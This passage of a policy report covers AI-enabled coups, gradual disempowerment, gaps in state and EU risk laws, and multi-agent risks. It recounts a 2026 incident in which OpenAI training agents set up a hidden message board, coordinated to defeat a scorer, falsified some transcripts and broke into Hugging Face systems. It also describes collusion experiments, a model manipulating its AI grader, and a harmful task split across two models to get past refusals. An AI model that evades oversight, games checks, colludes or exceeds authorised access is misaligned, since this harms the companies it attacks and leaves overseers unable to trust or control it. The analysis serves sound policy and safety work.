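That check is the need for other people's cooperation. As Davidson and colleagues point out, even dictators need personnel to use force and civil servants to run the government, and such people can refuse. In August 1991 an attempted coup in Moscow collapsed partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a plotter would have far fewer people to persuade. This is the premise on which the argument depends, and Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which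 AI could create the opportunity:

- Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone, rather than to the law or an institution.
- Somebody could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, even after others have adopted the systems.
- A few people could gain exclusive access to AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence.

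They think that the most likely plotters are heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that established democracies are also at risk.

The argument holds only if AI comes to surpass the best experts in several fields and armies or ministries rely on it heavily. A government that kept people in the important posts would keep much of the old check, though it would act somewhat more slowly.

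Readers raised a different objection in the comments on *AI-enabled coups*, a post summarising the report. If a plotter's AI seized a country and handed it over as instructed, people would at least have solved the problem of making AI obedient. Without the coup, the outcome might have been an AI takeover about as often as a free society, so preventing coups would achieve less than it seems. The reply was that a coup would make an AI takeover easier, because the plotter would have to trust AI systems with enormous power and could not easily have other people supervise them.

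### Measured against the legal texts

California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk by several conditions, all of which a harm must meet. The table shows how these conditions apply to the three arguments.

| Condition in the state laws | Accumulative collapse | Gradual disempowerment | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single incident | Only the final trigger | No | Probably |
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Yes, once the collapse begins | Not necessarily | Only if it is violent or destructive |
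| One of the listed behaviours by a frontier model | Only if the triggering attack lacked human oversight, for example | No | Probably not, if people direct the models |
| A material contribution by a developer | Possible for the trigger, very hard to prove for the earlier damage | Very hard to prove | Possible |

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the definition could cover the attack on the power grids but not the years of damage that made the blackout impossible to recover from. A developer could prepare carefully for such an attack without considering why society had become so fragile.

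Gradual disempowerment meets almost none of the conditions. Chin describes gradual loss of control as having no single responsible agent or defining event. Gradual disempowerment also falls outside the loss of control entry in these laws, which requires a model to evade its developer or user, because each model may be doing exactly what its owner wants.

The coup has an incident and a culprit, but the state laws count a model's attacks and crimes only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. In a coup, close oversight is part of the danger, because the plotters want models that follow their orders. A secretly loyal model might count as evading its users' control, but a bloodless coup might not do enough damage to meet the laws' thresholds. The exclusion for lawful federal activity could also matter, because a president who used AI to stay in power would presumably claim to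 be acting lawfully.

The EU's Code of Practice could cover more, because it requires companies to consider concentration of power when they look for additional risks. The coup is the most likely of the three to qualify. The AI Act requires a risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and the coup plausibly is, since Davidson and colleagues assume AI that surpasses top experts. A company could also test for it, for instance by checking whether its model helps someone plan an illegal seizure of power. But the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a coup might well involve such systems.

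The other two harms would be much harder to bring under the Act. Cheap, ordinary models could replace many workers or pollute public debate, so on the strict reading neither harm is specific to the most advanced models. On the looser reading, a company might accept that the most advanced models make the harm worse, but it could still argue that withholding its own would change nothing, since customers would buy a competitor's. That may be true, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe use this very feature to identify structural risks. A duty that covers only each company's own model is therefore badly suited to a harm that no single company could prevent.

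### Who should act, and who should watch

This leads many writers to look beyond model developers. Chin expects that much of the work on gradual loss of control would have to happen downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's basic needs are met. Competition law could limit how much of the economy a few AI companies control, and labour law could give workers a say in how employers use AI. Constitutional rules could prevent one official from commanding an automated army. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, likewise predicts that the remedies for most kinds of disempowerment will be political, because people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

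That last answer assumes part of what is in dispute about gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments will become less responsive to citizens. If that happens, people could keep the right to vote but achieve less and less with it. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and calls it "simply delusional" to expect today's democratic institutions to keep the power of AI and large technology companies in check, because those institutions have not reversed the inequalities that markets create. This is too strong, since taxes and benefits do reduce inequality in rich democracies, even if they don't remove it.

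The token tax paper proposes taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. It also warns that states that rely on taxes from AI could stop caring about their citizens, and a successful token tax could make a state more dependent on that revenue. To address this, the paper recommends passing such laws early, while governments still have an incentive to serve their people. A law that also guaranteed people a share of the money would protect them better than the tax alone.

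Developers still have a role, especially in preventing coups. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to audit their systems for secret loyalties, which an outside buyer may be unable to find without the developer's help. They also want projects to enforce rules against misuse and share access to their most advanced systems with several parties. They want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single company's model runs all those systems.

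But if each of these laws has its own authority, nobody may be responsible for noticing how the harms combine. Kasirzadeh calls this the "risk fragmentation problem". A labour ministry might see a modest fall in hiring, a competition authority a slightly more concentrated market, and an election regulator a few more fakes than at the last election. None would have reason to warn anyone, just as the regulator in the five-system example would see only an unchanged 10%.

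She proposes that a central authority oversee the most advanced AI while separate bodies monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for dangers to the whole banking system. Such a network could be useful without the power to block a model's release, but it would need to collect comparable figures over many years. Governments would also have to decide in advance who must respond when several of those figures get worse together.

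## Harms from many AI agents acting together

Testing AI agents one at a time, like regulating essential systems one at a time, can miss harms that arise from how they interact. Within days, a group of agents can do harm that no member would have done alone. In July 2026, such a group broke into a real company.

### How safe agents can form an unsafe group

The fullest account of these risks comes from Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They set aside any risk that a single system could pose in much the same way, and sort the rest into three kinds of failure:

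- Miscoordination: agents share a goal, but their actions don't fit together.
- Conflict: agents with different goals end up with a worse result than they could have had by cooperating, like fishing fleets that empty a shared sea.
- Collusion: agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example in a market.

One of their experiments shows how agents that each follow a sensible rule can still fail to coordinate. The researchers trained one model on the American convention of moving right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian convention of moving left. Either rule works if everybody follows it. When simulations combined the two models, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Testing either model only among drivers who follow the same convention would probably not have revealed the problem.

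Those were versions of GPT-3.5, and newer agents could often tell each other what they plan to do. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI improves. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which could get worse with more capable agents.

AI agents can collude without exchanging messages. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations, one of the cases in the 2025 report. In places with two competing stations, profit margins did not change when only one appeared to adopt pricing software, but they rose when both did.

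Hammond and colleagues also describe seven factors that make such failures more likely. Agents may have private information, or be unable to make credible promises. Competition may favour ruthless agents. Small errors can spread through a network, and agents that react to one another can set off feedback loops, as trading programs did in the brief American stock market crash of May 2010. Groups also create new security problems, because many agents can attack together and each agent is another target.

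The seventh factor is emergent agency, in which a group develops abilities or goals that none of its members has. The researchers had a case study for every factor except this one. As of February 2025, they knew of no group of advanced agents whose collective behaviour posed an obvious risk.

### Experiments on collusion

The Shanghai AI Laboratory made collusion one of the seven areas in its July 2025 risk analysis. Qibing Ren and colleagues, some of them from the laboratory, published a related study that year, *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*. They simulated groups of malicious agents that spread false stories or committed fraud in online shopping. Groups whose members made their own plans did more damage than groups with a central controller, and they changed tactics when the simulated platform flagged their posts. But the researchers had set up these agents to do harm, so the experiment provides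 little evidence about whether ordinary agents would start colluding by themselves.

In *Colosseum* (2026), researchers gave agents a joint task, gave some of them a secret channel, and measured how far the group's result fell below the best possible one. Most of the models showed some tendency to collude, but often only "on paper", plotting in their messages and then choosing actions that did the group little harm. An investigator who reads only the agents' messages could therefore overestimate the harm they do.

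Collusion also matters for safety because developers increasingly use one model to check another. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model on 120 invented documents that mentioned ways of manipulating language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When it expected another model to do the scoring, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases, although nobody had told it to. It never did so when it expected a human.

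In February 2026 the Shanghai laboratory dropped collusion as a separate area, five months before the attack on Hugging Face.

### The message board

According to OpenAI's technical report, the incident began in May, when an agent in training could not reach a file it needed. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note in a software store that all the agents used: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and began leaving their own.

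OpenAI had several chances to see how the problem was developing. By 26 May an internal team had noticed an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to agents in a cyber evaluation that were using the store to communicate, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI replaced it, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Those in charge of incident response did not yet understand how significant the messages were.

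OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and meant each to work alone, but the agents found more than one way to leave each other messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had used the main message board by 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. An internal research model ran roughly 95% of the agents involved in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, ran most or all of the rest.

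Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents therefore looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that a second check would disqualify any agent that had not done the task properly. METR concludes that they could have had perfect scores if they had handed in their answers.

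Instead they organised a research effort to defeat the imaginary check. One agent with a large budget took over an earlier agent's notes and assigned work to hundreds of others, which often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or indirectly. The agents developed rules for vetoing each other's plans, and eventually signatures to prevent impersonation. The veto rules sometimes failed. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

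The group could also do things a lone agent couldn't. An agent stops running when it submits its work, so it can't learn how the scoring works and then try again. On the board, some agents agreed to submit early or risk ruining their own tasks so that the others would learn something. Recruiters looked for agents that had little left to lose, and one told a reluctant volunteer that its sacrifice would save "hundreds". METR thinks that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones alone. How much the cooperation helped overall is less clear, because the group had found no general way past the scoring by 13 July.

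The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. On 11 July, after one agent found a way in, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined, and about 700 took part in total. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. The attacking agents reached Hugging Face's production systems, and OpenAI reports that they downloaded four private code repositories.

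A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR couldn't establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own agents.

### What the investigators concluded

Many agents identified the attack as outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This rarely stopped them, although METR found one agent that called the activity malicious and did not take part.

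The two investigations differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI describes the break-in as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR thinks most agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. It had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak, and 97 showed interest in the scorer. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group, though many agents did help at some disadvantage to themselves.

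OpenAI calls the incident the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". It attributes the behaviour to impossible tasks, models that rarely gave up, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. Training may also have contributed. The research model had trained during the weeks when the earlier message board existed, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round the limits of their environments. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate in certain cases.

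METR's evidence has limits. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, to read them. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught one. They also found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it read about.

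### Cyber offence, loss of control, or both

The incident fits two headings on the short list, but none of the main texts deals with it completely.

| Text | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Coordination between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Fits the listed behaviour, but the harm is too small | Fits the listed behaviour, but the harm is too small | Not mentioned |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably fits | Fits | Collusion is a possible source of risk |
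| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Tracked | No category of its own | No category |

The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. Either is enough to meet the part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk that concerns a model's behaviour. But the definition also sets a threshold for harm, and neither investigation describes anything close to 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The law also requires developers to plan for foreseeable risks, and after July OpenAI would struggle to argue that a larger attack of this kind was unforeseeable.

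It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the incident to California. The incident caused no known injuries, so it would not count as a reportable loss of control. The category most likely to apply is the one for models that deceive their developer. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. Both found that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, with little or no sign that they were trying to fool people. A regulator could argue that fooling a scorer is as dangerous as fooling people, but OpenAI would have a reasonable defence.

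The EU Code fits the facts better, because its entry on loss of control sets no minimum level of damage. But the AI Act covers models that companies place on the EU market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the research model. The rules might therefore apply more clearly to GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about one agent in 20, than to the research model, which did most of the work.

The "Critical" cyber level in OpenAI's own framework includes novel attacks on hardened targets from a single high-level instruction. OpenAI's report says the agents showed they could "successfully attack hardened production environments", and nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. But the threshold describes what one model can do, and this attack took 700 copies working together. The framework doesn't specify whether what the copies achieved together counts as the model's ability.

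They probably should. The copies had the same training and mostly the same weights, and anyone who can run one can run 700 with enough computing power. On this view, a multi-agent category is unnecessary as long as companies also test their models in groups.

### When the agents belong to different companies

That solution works less well when the agents come from different developers. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jones and colleagues tried to get AI models to write code with deliberate security flaws. They used a leading model that had the skill but refused harmful requests, and a weaker model that complied because its safeguards had been removed but lacked the skill. Either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the researchers gave each model only the parts of the work it could do and would not refuse, the success rate rose to 43%.

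The models were Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 2. Both are old, but the problem for regulators remains. Anthropic could truthfully report that its model had refused the harmful request, and Meta could truthfully report that its model was too weak to fulfil it. The EU Code and SB 53 make each company responsible for its own models, so both companies' assessments could miss a danger that appears only when the models are used together.

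Joint tests would help, but Hammond and colleagues point out that rivals may not want to show each other unreleased systems. They suggest that government safety institutes or the Frontier Model Forum could organise the tests. They also warn that it is often unclear who is liable for harm by a single agent, and that when several agents are involved, a court would also have to divide the blame among them. Most of these difficulties did not arise in the July attack because one company ran all the agents.

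### Did the list catch the danger or hide it?

The incident can count as a success for the short list. OpenAI was running ExploitGym because cyber offence was one of its categories, and the behaviour appeared during a test of a model that no customer had used. Containment failed, but companies can improve containment without adding a new category. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. Using ChatGPT's system prompt and software can cut that rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's production monitoring system would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Ordinary safeguards for individual agents might therefore have prevented the attack.

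The other reading is that the list led OpenAI to test for the wrong thing. ExploitGym measures how well an agent can hack when it works alone. A low rate of bad behaviour in such tests can be misleading when a company runs very many agents. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start an unauthorised message board. A tester who watched 100 separate agents would have a 99% chance of seeing none of them do it, but a run of 30,000 agents would have a 95% chance of including at least one that did. In July a single agent started the main board, and more than 50 others joined within hours.

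The early warnings also partly support this reading. A note asking for a missing file is neither a cyberattack nor an escape. In early July OpenAI dealt with the security flaws, which matched its cyber category, but agents could still leave messages for one another. But better incident response might have prevented this, since staff had seen the board by late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the episode mainly as a failure to act on the warnings.

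The categories of cyber offence and loss of control seem to describe the harm adequately but to be poor at identifying its early stages. If OpenAI had treated any unauthorised contact between isolated agents as a serious incident, it would have had a reason to stop in May, weeks before anyone attacked Hugging Face's production systems. Such a rule is easy to write for agents that should never have contact, but it would be much harder to apply to products in which agents cooperate by design. OpenAI also argues that communication between agents is not dangerous in itself.

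### Responses since July

OpenAI shut down the research model and its relatives in late July. It plans stronger containment, more monitoring of agents' written reasoning, better alignment training and a central process for handling incidents. These measures would make another secret message board less likely and easier to find, but they don't add multi-agent risk to the list of tracked categories. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's latest policies both predate the attack.

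In late July METR, an outside investigator, called for independent inquiries into serious misbehaviour by AI agents. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to ask whether copies of a model had colluded and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. Its own investigation answered only the first question, because METR and OpenAI had agreed on a narrower set, and it did not assess OpenAI's planned remedies. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one.

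METR notes that other companies' agents, like OpenAI's, have reportedly set up improvised message boards, and links to an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues had proposed that such institutes help organise multi-agent tests. Publishing an incident report is a smaller step, but it lets one developer learn from another's mistakes before their agents interact.

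In Washington the attack strengthened demands for binding rules. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders, citing "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" (ARI, 2026). The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Future of Life Institute and Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. They asked for mandatory safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal law that leaves states free to go further.

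None of these demands is specifically about groups of agents. The letter describes the recent incidents as models "escaping human oversight and even committing cybersecurity crimes", which fall under the two existing headings. The signatories may have wanted to leave the details to the government, and an agency with the power to set standards could later require companies to test agents in groups. But a standard that only repeated the current list would let auditors approve a model after testing one copy at a time.
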